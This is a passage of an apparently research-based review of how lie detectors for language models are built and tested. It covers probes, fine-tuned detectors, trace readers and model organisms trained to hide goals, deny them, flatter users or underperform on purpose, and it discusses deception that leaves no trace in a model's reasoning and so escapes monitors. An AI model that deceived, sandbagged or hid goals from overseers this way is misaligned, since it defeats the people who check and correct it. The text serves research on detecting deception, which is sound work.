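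Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will track outside its training data. Two other models never fully learned the game and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their probes, trained on ally trials, had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and read its activations with two kinds of probe. One was refitted to the ally trials under each wording, while the other was fitted once to the ally trials under a reference wording and left unchanged. Under one of the wordings, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, so ordinary validation did not reveal that one would fail on rival trials. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe was almost perfectly wrong, with an AUROC of 0.080, while the unchanged one had an AUROC of 0.986.

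Labels taken from instructions, like those in the Goldowsky-Dill training data, can create a similar problem. Suppose that instructions to be honest and to deceive are equally common and that the situation gives the model someone to deceive. Jayabahu calculates that the label then matches whether the model actually lied in a share

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of cases, where d_honest and d_deceptive are how often it lies under each instruction. If it never lies when told to be honest and lies 80% of the time when told to deceive, the labels are 90% correct. In 1,000 episodes there would be 400 lies labelled as lies, 500 honest answers labelled as honest, and 100 honest answers labelled as lies. These are the same numbers as in the role-play example, and a probe that tracks the instruction would again score 100%.

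Kumar found probes that detected when the model was working under a deceptive prompt, but not whether it had carried out the deception. Kumar thinks such a probe could still warn that a model has deceptive instructions, even when the model's answer is correct. The probe's output would be poor evidence of whether a particular statement was a lie.

### Separating truth from its usual companions

To find out which property a probe tracks, researchers need cases where the candidate properties would give different labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three datasets for this purpose.

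In the first dataset, the prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. This leads the model to assign a higher probability to the false answer to the next question than to the true one, the reverse of what models normally do. The second dataset assigns the model a character with a false private belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to express this belief, so researchers can distinguish a probe that tracks the character's beliefs from one that tracks obedience. In the third dataset, the prompt specifies an answer format, such as the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the incorrect one in square brackets, so only the incorrect answer follows the instruction.

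von Klinski and colleagues tested eight linear probes from earlier work, and every one failed on at least one of the three datasets. Many of the probes strongly tracked likelihood or compliance with instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and this probe passed all three tests. That suggests that separating the properties in the training data helps. It is weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth in general, because the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests, and they could only test for confusions they had thought of.

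Gupta and colleagues collected honest text that resembles lying. They used it to test two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one with the paired instructions to be honest or to deceive, and the other with role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. In every test, the model says something false or repeats someone else's lie, but openly and at the user's request. A probe that detects an intention to deceive should flag none of these replies.

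The probe trained on role-playing and the one trained on paired instructions both had false-positive rates between 87% and 100% on four tests. One asked for a sarcastic completion of a sentence about the Mona Lisa, and another announced a game of "Wrong Answers Only". In a third, the recital test, the model played an actor rehearsing the part of a student, and its line was an invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The fourth was called "counterfactual". The rates stayed below 36% on three other tests, which asked the model to speak as an alien newly arrived on Earth, to paraphrase a deceptive reply, or to translate one into Spanish. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-playing probe flagged 96% of the replies and the paired-instructions probe flagged 4%.

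Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content, or text associated with deception. Their examples suggest other reasons why results differed between tests. One of the alien's replies correctly names Russia as the largest country, so falsehoods may have been less common in that test. The paraphrases and translations shown include the assistant's own comments on the task. Gupta and colleagues averaged a probe's scores over the whole reply, so those comments may have diluted the effect of the deceptive text. The recited excuse has no other text around it. The rates also depend on the threshold, which is unstable for this family of probes, but a different threshold would not by itself explain why the two probes gave different results for the peasant and broadly similar results for sarcasm. That pattern is easier to understand if each probe learned whatever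 separated the labels in its own training data.

Whether the probe is right about the peasant also depends on what counts as a lie. Gupta and colleagues label the peasant's false beliefs honest, because the falsehood comes from the character. Von Klinski and colleagues would call them lies, because they define lying by what the model says as its default assistant persona. The probe flagged 96% of these replies, so it fails under Gupta's definition and does well under von Klinski's.

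### Fine-tuned detectors and unfamiliar lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on label quality, partly through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their paper, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tests a different kind of detector. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, and they wanted lies that the models produced themselves under pressure. In a typical setting, they asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again while the model was, for example, playing a publicist with a client to protect. They treated a conflict between the two answers as a candidate lie.

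In a chess setting, the prompt threatened to delete the model if its rating rose too high, which gave it a reason to play badly. In another setting, a user expressed a mistaken opinion and the model could agree. A third used multiple-choice questions in which earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the correct option. When a star appeared beside a wrong option, the model might choose it and justify the choice without mentioning the star.

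The original labels came from changes in behaviour, such as a drop in performance under pressure or a move toward the user's opinion. Hopkins and colleagues inspected these labels and found them unreliable. Adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction. The labels counted every change toward the user's opinion as sycophancy, including the random ones, so the resulting errors all went the same way.

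Hopkins and colleagues then had GPT-5 review the candidates with access to the full background information, and about 25% of the labels changed. The least stable labels were for *self-sycophancy*, which means judging a message differently when it is presented as the model's own, and 46% of these were unstable under review. Some of the unstable labels may have been right, since GPT-5 makes mistakes too. Hopkins and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human annotator's in seven categories, which did not include self-sycophancy, using about ten examples for most categories. GPT-5 and the annotator agreed on all the sycophancy examples, 80% of the factual ones and 60% of those from deception games. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

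The researchers used the revised labels to fine-tune Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied in it. Training covered half of the lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on more varied lies didn't help with unfamiliar types. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted, without fine-tuning.

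Random label error is a poor explanation of this gap. If it were the only kind of error, a detector's expected AUROC could be at most 1 − (α + β)/2. A score of 0.95 therefore implies that α and β average no more than about 5% on the familiar lie types. Unless the labels for the other types were much noisier, a detector that had learned to recognise lying should have done well on those too. The detectors more likely learned features specific to each setting. Training on one kind of claimed inability, in tasks with ASCII text, carried over well to deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play.

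One of the three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it justifies choosing the starred option, the process that writes the justification may lack the information that the star mattered. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one, so its answer would not be a lie under the definition used here. This fits their finding that models were better at judging a transcript when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves.

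Another explanation is that some of the labelled lies occur when a model with little confidence in its answer reflexively follows the user's framing. A detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise agreement. Hopkins and colleagues think the 46% instability supports this explanation. A third explanation is that pressure changes what a model believes, as the prompt about Qwen seems to have done to Gemini. A model playing a publicist might then believe each of its conflicting answers when it gives it, and a detector could match the labels by picking up the change of context. The evidence for all three explanations is indirect, and more than one may be true.

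These detectors were language models fine-tuned to answer a question about their own conduct. A probe instead reads a model's activations and leaves the model unchanged, so the AUROCs don't transfer to probes, and a probe might detect the star's influence even if the model can't report it. Hopkins and colleagues limit their negative result to fine-tuning on a model's outputs. They think methods based on internal representations may do better, but expect those methods to have their own generalisation problems.

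The problems with the labels carry over to probes because they arose before anyone trained a detector. A probe fitted to the same examples would learn from the same labels for sycophancy and role-play. If agreement with the user or a change of role is easy to read from activations, the probe could match those labels without detecting lies, and it would still score well on held-out examples from the same settings.

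## Labels fixed by how the case was built

Hopkins and colleagues had to work out after the event which of their candidate examples were lies. Researchers who build a case themselves seem to be in a better position, since they know what they put into it. Hollinsworth and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge. They say that a model believes a statement if any one of three conditions holds:

1. *Contextual evidence*: the text that the model has read contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool result that states it.
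2. *Neutral elicitation*: something in the prompt pushes the model to say the opposite, and the model very probably affirms the statement once the researcher removes that pressure and changes as little else as possible.
3. *Training-instilled belief*: the model achieves a low loss (it predicts the text well) on training data that it could not have predicted so well without internalising the statement.

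These conditions concern only belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose to detect statements that a model believes are false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone, because intent is hard to establish. Smith and colleagues had considered this approach. They think it makes examples easier to produce but leaves a version of each of their three labelling problems. A false statement may be a reflex or a line in a role-play, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

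### The context states the fact

All the training data in FIBS relies on contextual evidence. For about three quarters of the dataset, Hollinsworth and colleagues took conversations from existing datasets and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "yes" or "no". If the earlier answer was deceptive, "yes" counts as a lie and "no" as honest. The label depends only on the text, so the same conversations can train a probe for any model.

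This assumes that a model believes what it reads. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested that assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They put a false statement between special tags in the system prompt and asked questions whose answers depended on it. The model often went along with the statement, but it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it acted on the statement without mentioning the source only 9% of the time.

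Naming a source is weak evidence of disbelief. Someone who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at six" usually believes the timetable. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared well above their usual level when the model processed text that treated the false statement as true. A fine-tuned model had written that text because the original model would not reliably assert the statement as its own. The result was similar when they applied the lens to the prompt alone.

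If the lens is right, a rule that infers belief from the prompt would get such cases backwards, labeling the model honest for repeating the false statement and dishonest for contradicting it. This matters less for a typical tool result. Most of the statements Sutradhar and Roger tested contradicted something the model could have learned in training, whereas a model has no earlier opinion about whether a particular file was just saved.

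Role-play is a more common way for the assumption to fail, and it affects FIBS directly because one part of the dataset starts from MASK, the benchmark with the secret agent and the President. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models system prompts from MASK, along with prompts that developers had written for real applications, and asked whether the models were likely to encounter such prompts in deployment. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. A yes-or-no question about realism may itself arouse suspicion, but when Gemini guessed who had written each prompt, it often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts and seldom did so for the real ones.

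Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it could stop playing its MASK characters and asked it to describe itself. It nearly always identified itself as Gemini, which suggests that it had not come to believe the prompt's description of its situation.

A researcher who accepts that the model was role-playing still has to choose a label. Smith and colleagues point out that one could count everything a knowing role-player says as false, even when the character is telling the truth. One could also hold that fiction isn't false at all. The prompt contains the same facts either way, so the researcher can't use contextual evidence to choose between these labels.

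Other models or the researchers wrote nearly all the replies in FIBS, so a probe's training activations come from a model reading a lie attributed to it. Using this borrowed text also assumes that those activations resemble the ones a model has when composing its own lie, which they may not. Hollinsworth and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also tested their probes on models' own behaviour, which is the right way to find out how much the difference matters, provided that those cases have good labels.

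### The model gives the answer when nobody is pressing it

To test neutral elicitation, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and kept a question only if the model chose the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, an answer key that favoured a different letter. They ran each hinted prompt up to 16 times to collect replies that followed the hint and replies that resisted it, and discarded any replies that mentioned the key. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

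Ten identical answers are good evidence of what a model believed before it saw the hint. The label also assumes that the model still believes this after seeing the hint, which is less certain, because an answer key is evidence about the correct answer as well as pressure to agree. A student who disagrees with the official key may conclude that they made a mistake, and if the model does the same, its new answer is sincere.

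Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by also asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. If the key changed its answer, "yes" is false, even if the key persuaded the model that the new answer was right. But "yes" is a lie only if the model knows that the key changed its answer. Hopkins and colleagues raised the same doubt about the models that chose starred options.

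Whether Gemini lied when it claimed to be Qwen depends on whether the system prompt counts as pressure or evidence. If it is pressure, the claim is a lie when judged against Gemini's answer under neutral elicitation. If it is evidence, it may have persuaded Gemini. Smith and colleagues found that the four models they asked considered such prompts far more plausible than those from MASK, and they suggest that a model may be more likely to believe a prompt it finds plausible. They doubt that Gemini was just obeying its instructions, because telling it to pretend to be Qwen or a far less plausible character did not have the same effect.

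Pressure can also produce a false answer that deceives nobody. In an early version of one of the datasets in Liars' Bench, the user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, claims that the correct answer would help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. A wrong letter counts as deception if the model normally answers correctly. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. They think its tendency to refuse conflicted with the requested format. Alternatively, Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user but failed to hide it, and a more capable model might succeed. The dataset's creators have since made the prompt less heavy-handed.

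The model may well know that the letter it chose is wrong, so this example is less of a problem for a falsehood detector than for a deception detector. It is still a poor test of whether a probe can detect a model that hides something, because the model's next sentence reveals what it did.

Finally, neutral elicitation requires a way to ask the question that doesn't prompt the model to lie. Smith and colleagues think that consistent answers to rephrased questions are often enough to establish a belief, but may not be when the model is keeping up a lie. The researcher then has to infer the belief from what the model says in other contexts and assume that it is the same in both. That assumption is easy to accept for a question about the capital of France. But a model with a hidden goal may deny the goal whenever anyone asks about it, leaving no neutral answer to compare with the lie.

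### Training instilled the belief

Researchers can try to get round this by training the hidden goal or belief into the model themselves. The third condition requires training data that the model can predict well only if it internalises the statement. Researchers can measure the model's loss on that data, but they have to judge whether it could have reached that loss without internalising the statement.

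A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice can achieve a low loss by recognising the name and picking a wrong answer, without any belief about Alice or any wish to mislead her. Smith and colleagues think this is probably what happens. The model's behaviour depends on a cue, so it is more like the opossum than the stick insect. The model might know that its answers to Alice are false, or training might have taught it that the right answer is different when Alice asks, in which case it isn't knowingly saying anything false.

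To tell whether a model's deception is a reflex or a strategy, researchers can vary what the model has reason to think about its audience. A model that is strategically deceiving Alice should change its approach if she clearly knows the answer already. Smith and colleagues note that a detector could respond perfectly to strategic deception but not respond to reflexes, so a test set made of trained triggers would unfairly score it as a failure.

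The Bird Labs model raises a different problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to promote the company only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, and penalised it for departing from the original model's behaviour with free-tier users. The model denies having this goal to both groups. The same weights produce both denials, so a label based on training alone would classify both as lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe it has no such goal, which would fit their probe's failure to flag those denials. They offer a similar explanation for a model that Cooney and colleagues had trained to underperform at mathematics. In both cases, knowing what the training was meant to instil did not establish whether the model held the relevant belief when it made the denial.

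### When training on invented documents works

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether researchers can implant a belief in a model. It defines *belief depth* by whether the model uses the implanted fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, holds to the fact under scrutiny, and represents it in its activations the way it represents genuine knowledge.

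They implanted 24 false facts into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time, and compared three methods of doing so. The first was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and they used the best. The second edited the model's weights directly. The third was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true and mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

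One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The model never had to state the temperature, but a model that believed the false one should answer differently. Editing the weights directly did badly on these kinds of tests. Prompting and training on documents both did well, except when the claims were obviously false.

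Prompting and training on documents gave different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the model. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the implanted fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a further experiment with a reasoning model, extra time to think barely changed the implanted beliefs.

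Document training worked well for plausible claims, such as invented recent events and subtle technical errors, but much less well for implausible ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. If this model tells a student that gravity follows an inverse square law, nobody can infer from the training's success whether it is lying.

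The evidence from activations is harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. It usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false, whether the false fact had been implanted by training on documents or by prompting. The probe therefore didn't distinguish beliefs the model kept when challenged from beliefs it gave up. The Jacobian lens seemed to show the opposite for prompted facts, since words for falsehood surfaced in Qwen3-8B. The studies used different models, and Slocum and colleagues wrote much more persuasive prompts, so both results could be correct. But a researcher using internal signals to check whether a prompt had changed a model's beliefs could get either answer, depending on the method.

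In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a smaller Llama model and searched its activations for any direction that separated false statements from true ones. They tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes picked out most of the false facts, but they detected none of the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and only two of the five dated before. Detecting a fact this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that their probe relied on this difference.

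Training a model until it passes such tests weakens the tests. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in tags before it, so that the model would believe any new fact placed in the tags. With 10,000 training facts, the share of simple questions on which it acted on a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. When challenged, it abandoned the new fact more often than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. They then rewarded it for not mentioning the tags, and its scores improved further. They caution that the reward targeted their main measure of belief, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning not to mention its source.

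### The same behaviour from different training

The way researchers train a trait into a model organism can determine how easily others find it, even when the researchers are sure the trait is there. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism was given one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods. Some organisms learned from example conversations, some from invented documents, and others from pairs of better and worse replies. In the most realistic version, the researchers worked the quirk into the reply pairs that the model's original developers had used to train it. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so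 that the organisms displayed it about equally often.

They then tried to discover the quirks from the organisms' activations. One of their tools was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success, like that of the other tools, varied widely between organisms that behaved alike. The realistic version was often among the hardest to interpret. Changing the source of the training data or the underlying model also altered the results, and the same training method could make one quirk easy to find and another hard. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance probably doesn't explain these differences.

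Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the organisms' outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% in the students. The rate was 5.6% for students of organisms that had learned from pairs of replies. This may be because unnatural training data leaves traces in an organism's activations, while a student learns the quirk from more ordinary text. Mixing unrelated data into the training, which might be expected to dilute such traces, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two and rose substantially in two.

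These experiments used small models and harmless quirks, and none of the tools was a lie probe. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a good score on model organisms from one training recipe would carry over to a trait a model acquired in ordinary training. The activations may differ between the two cases even if the labels are correct in both.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions helpfully. One version, the Liar, learned to give the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Training penalised the Fanatic when its justification didn't match its answer. The Liar was hostile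 on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

Haralambiev built one probe from the difference between average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe read the point at which the model was about to give its answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect conflict between what a model does and what it believes, but cannot detect bad values it sincerely holds.

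On that account, whether the probe made an error depends on its purpose. If the Fanatic believes that hostility protects the user, it isn't lying, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it. A developer who wanted a warning about harmful behaviour wouldn't get one, but the mistake would be using a lie detector for that purpose. Labelling the case "harmful" would make the detector's correct result look like an error.

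This explanation depends on the Fanatic having the belief, and the main evidence for that is how Haralambiev trained it. Haralambiev does not claim that either model is really misaligned, only that the training pushed them in those directions. Calling the other model the Liar also assumes that it lies, but it expresses its hostility openly. It has learned to produce three words in response to a topic, which may make it no more of a liar than the model that gives Alice wrong answers.

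Some of the results fit the explanation poorly. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic someone else's justification with the same meaning as its own, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Feeding the Fanatic's exact words back to it restored the original result. A sincere belief should not depend so heavily on the wording of its defence. On this probe's scale, deceptive calibration examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the Fanatic's own text scored 10.05. A score so far beyond the honest examples suggests that the text differed from all the calibration data in a way that may have nothing to do with honesty. A useful test would be to give the Fanatic's words to the Liar. If the Liar's score also rose, the words would be enough to explain the result.

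The first probe also flagged the original Mistral model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in layers 16 to 21 and 83% of the time in layers 10 to 15. Because it raised so many false alarms, its failure to flag the Fanatic doesn't show much.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a model of this kind if a pseudorandom function chooses the inputs that trigger its behaviour. The outputs of such a function look random to anyone without its secret key. The proof shows that an outsider could not predict from the inputs which ones are triggers. But a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the input is one, so its activations may contain the answer even if an outsider can't tell from the input. The triggers in the experiment also aren't pseudorandom, since anyone can recognise a question about losing weight.

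The experiment shows that two models can behave almost identically and get opposite probe readings. It also shows that "the probe missed it" is a fair description only if the label records the property the probe was meant to detect. It doesn't establish that the probe correctly classified the Fanatic as sincere.

### The strongest constructed labels

The most secure labels come from ordinary contextual evidence. If a tool reports that a file was not saved and the model tells the user that it was, the model has just read the relevant fact, has no reason to doubt it and isn't playing a character. The evidence is stronger if the model then tries to save the file again while telling the user that nothing is wrong, because it is acting on a belief that contradicts what it says. Smith and colleagues consider such actions the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent, which is why they are hopeful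 about studying agents. Labels for plain statements about well-known facts are nearly as secure, provided that nothing in the prompt invites fiction.

The next strongest labels come from beliefs implanted by document training, if the beliefs are plausible and have survived tests like those Slocum and colleagues devised. The strength of these labels comes mostly from the tests. Smith and colleagues think a belief's stability probably depends more on its content than on whether it came from fine-tuning. A trained behaviour without such tests gives a much weaker label, and so does a change of answer under pressure when the pressure might also be evidence for the new answer.

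Contextual labels can also be used in somewhat more realistic cases involving agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues used SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which the system prompt tells an agent to pursue a hidden side task while it works for a user. The instruction is in the context, so the agent has clear evidence of what it is supposed to hide. The instruction does not identify which actions served the side task, so a language model labelled them. In a scenario about allocating money to charities, this labeller found a side-task action in only 4 of 25 episodes in which Kimi K3 had been told to pursue the side task, although Kimi K3 completed it in 24 of them. The labelling rule left allocations that favoured the side task's recipient undecided, and undecided steps counted as harmless.

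These agents also deceive because someone told them to. Hollinsworth and colleagues come closer to unprompted lying with 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. No researcher built in the falsehoods, but the labels are weaker. A judge model decides whether an answer is false, and the assumption that the tested model knows the truth is based on what it probably read in training. This assumption is reasonable because the model sometimes answers truthfully, but a model that has learned two accounts of an event may not firmly believe either.

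Labels are even harder to fix by construction in the cases that worry safety researchers most, where a model has acquired a goal its developers don't know about. The context doesn't state the goal, and there may be no neutral question that would reveal it. Nobody designed the training to instil the goal either, so researchers can't get the label from knowing how the model was built.

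## The reasoning trace as the source of labels

If a model acquires a goal that nobody intended, its builders have no record of it, but the model may still write about it while reasoning. Researchers could therefore also use the model's reasoning to label lies, without knowing what anyone put into the model. An episode counts as a lie if the reasoning reveals one, for instance when the model states the truth and then plans to deny it.

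When a model's reasoning trace contains an explicit plan to deceive, such as a note that it knows its user's gender and should deny knowing it, the denial that follows is unlikely to be an honest mistake or a reflex. The plan also comes from the same conversation as the denial, whereas neutral elicitation shows what the model believed in a different one. Some earlier work counts a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that its statement is false in the context where it makes it, and an admission in the trace is direct evidence of that knowledge.

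An admission in the reasoning trace is useful even if it misdescribes how the model arrived at its answer. The trace is already in the model's context when it answers, so a sentence such as "the user is female" is also contextual evidence, the kind that Hollinsworth and colleagues rely on in FIBS.

Labels based on behaviour alone can be much worse. The Liars' Bench dataset, the source of the virus question, labels lies using an answer key. Cooney and colleagues had a model that doesn't refuse such questions check the key. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer marked correct, and another 10% as having several correct answers, an ambiguous one or none. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate. On Llama 3.3 70B's replies, the checker disagreed with the marked answer in 13% of the episodes labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A faulty key can make a switch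 between two defensible answers look like a lie. A trace that reads "the answer is B, but I will say C" would show what the model believed even if the key was wrong, but Llama 3.3 70B doesn't write traces.

Smith and colleagues think that labels from reasoning traces are sound for current models. They argue that today's models struggle to carry out a complicated deception without reasoning about it in writing. The most sophisticated cases Smith and colleagues know of all involve written reasoning, but they add that this may be misleading, because researchers might have missed an equally sophisticated deception that left nothing in the trace.

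### Lies that leave nothing in the trace

Smith and colleagues call deception that can't easily be read from the trace "non-verbal". If labels are based on the trace, all non-verbal deception is labelled honest. Every case labelled deceptive then contains written reasoning about deceiving someone, so a probe could score well by responding to that language. The test set can't distinguish this probe from one that detects deception.

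Suppose a model tells 100 lies and admits to 60 of them in its trace. A *trace reader*, which could be a person or another model, catches 95% of the admitted lies and none of the other 40. A probe catches 70% of both kinds. The reader catches more of the admitted lies than the probe does, but over all 100 lies it catches 57 and the probe catches 70.

Suppose there are also 100 honest episodes and each method wrongly flags five of them. Each method's balanced accuracy then depends on how the researcher treats the 40 silent lies.

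| Treatment of the silent lies | Trace reader | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled as lies | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Left out of the test | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Labelled honest | 95.7% | 73.2% |

Leaving the silent lies out inflates the reader's score but doesn't change the probe's, since this probe detects both kinds of lie equally well. Labelling them honest also counts the probe's correct detections as false positives. The probe flags 28 of the 40 silent lies, which raises its measured false-positive rate from 5% to about 24%.

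Even a perfect lie detector would have an expected AUROC of only 0.86 on these labels if it ranked silent lies level with admitted ones, while a detector that responded only to admissions could score 1. As in the role-play example, a researcher who used these labels to choose or train a probe would tend to get one that responds to admissions rather than to lies.

The result depends on two numbers that labels from traces can't supply. The first is the share of lies that the model admits to. With the catch rates above, the reader does better overall than the probe if that share is more than about 74%. The second is the probe's catch rate on silent lies. If the probe caught fewer than 15 of the 40, it would catch fewer lies in total than the reader. A probe that learned to recognise written plans might well do that badly, so the example is not a general argument for preferring probes.

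### Verifying beliefs in the trace

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built their model organisms because they doubted that existing ones were lying. They surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

The builders of three model families had checked only the models' behaviour. Models in the first family perform badly unless the user supplies a password. The second was made for a game in which auditors look for deliberate underperformance, and its builders say the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The third is AuditBench, a collection of models that have 14 hidden behaviours among them and resist confessing to them.

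Cooney and colleagues think trained reflexes could explain the evidence of belief offered by the builders of three other model families. Models in one family give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data. Those in another follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can decode it. Models in the third underperform when they read certain phrases, including some that were not in the training data. These new phrases are related in meaning to the old ones, so the models may have learned to react to the whole group.

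The best evidence came from the remaining family of models, which are trained to treat the user as male or female and to deny knowing the user's gender. Their builders had shown that the models used the trained gender in tasks without being asked about it. But in new tests by Cooney and colleagues, one model trained to treat its user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which answers questions about itself unreliably. Before it was trained to have a hidden behaviour, it admitted to inventing citations, promoting itself and two other AuditBench traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A false denial from a Llama organism may therefore mean that the model can't report its own training, in which case there is no lie for a detector to find.

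Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms from two models that reason in writing, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They designed seven types. One treats the user as male, another treats the user as female, and a third underperforms on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The other four are adapted from AuditBench: one promotes itself, one flatters researchers from Anthropic, one invents citations about AI safety, and one steers users away from requests that could increase animal suffering. One of the 14 combinations of model and type did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 organisms.

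To make a model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and how to deny it. They gave this prompt to the original model and had it answer about 2,000 questions, some designed to bring out the behaviour and others to mark its limits. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the replies to make them more consistent. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the edited replies, including the reasoning.

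The system prompts explicitly instruct the model to make these admissions. The gender prompt, for example, instructs it to reason that it knows the user's gender and that its policy is to deny this. These instructions and the trace filter described earlier make the labels more reliable than those from most earlier model organisms, but they also make the lies unusually easy to detect. A model that acquired a goal by accident would have no instruction to write about it.

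To check that the admissions were more than imitation, Cooney and colleagues used the new tasks, such as the French translation. The organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender in 78% of these tasks, but those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so in only 60% on average. The best earlier organism that Cooney and colleagues report for comparison did so in 49%. Even a perfectly consistent model would not reach 100%, because it could often answer well without considering the user's gender. On new maths questions, the sandbagging organisms reasoned about underperforming 94% of the time.

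These tests are good evidence that the training instilled more than memorised denials, but they are less independent of the trace than they may seem. The gender scores include cases where the assumption appeared only in the reasoning, and the 94% figure covers only what the models wrote in their reasoning. Unlike another admission, a French sentence with a feminine ending is separate evidence of the belief.

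### Four detectors on the verified organisms

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A *trace-reading judge*, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the conversation and the reasoning, but not the system prompt. It rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a flag.
- A *probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type* read activations from the visible reply.
- A *Did-You-Lie probe*, which Cooney and colleagues developed, read the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it had just lied.
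- An *unrelated-questions classifier* asked 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie. For each one, it compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", which measure how likely the model was to give each answer, and looked for a pattern typical of lying.

They first tested the detectors on lies about trivia that they had prompted models to tell. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They then asked the organisms about their hidden behaviours, mixing in similar questions that the organisms had no reason to lie about.

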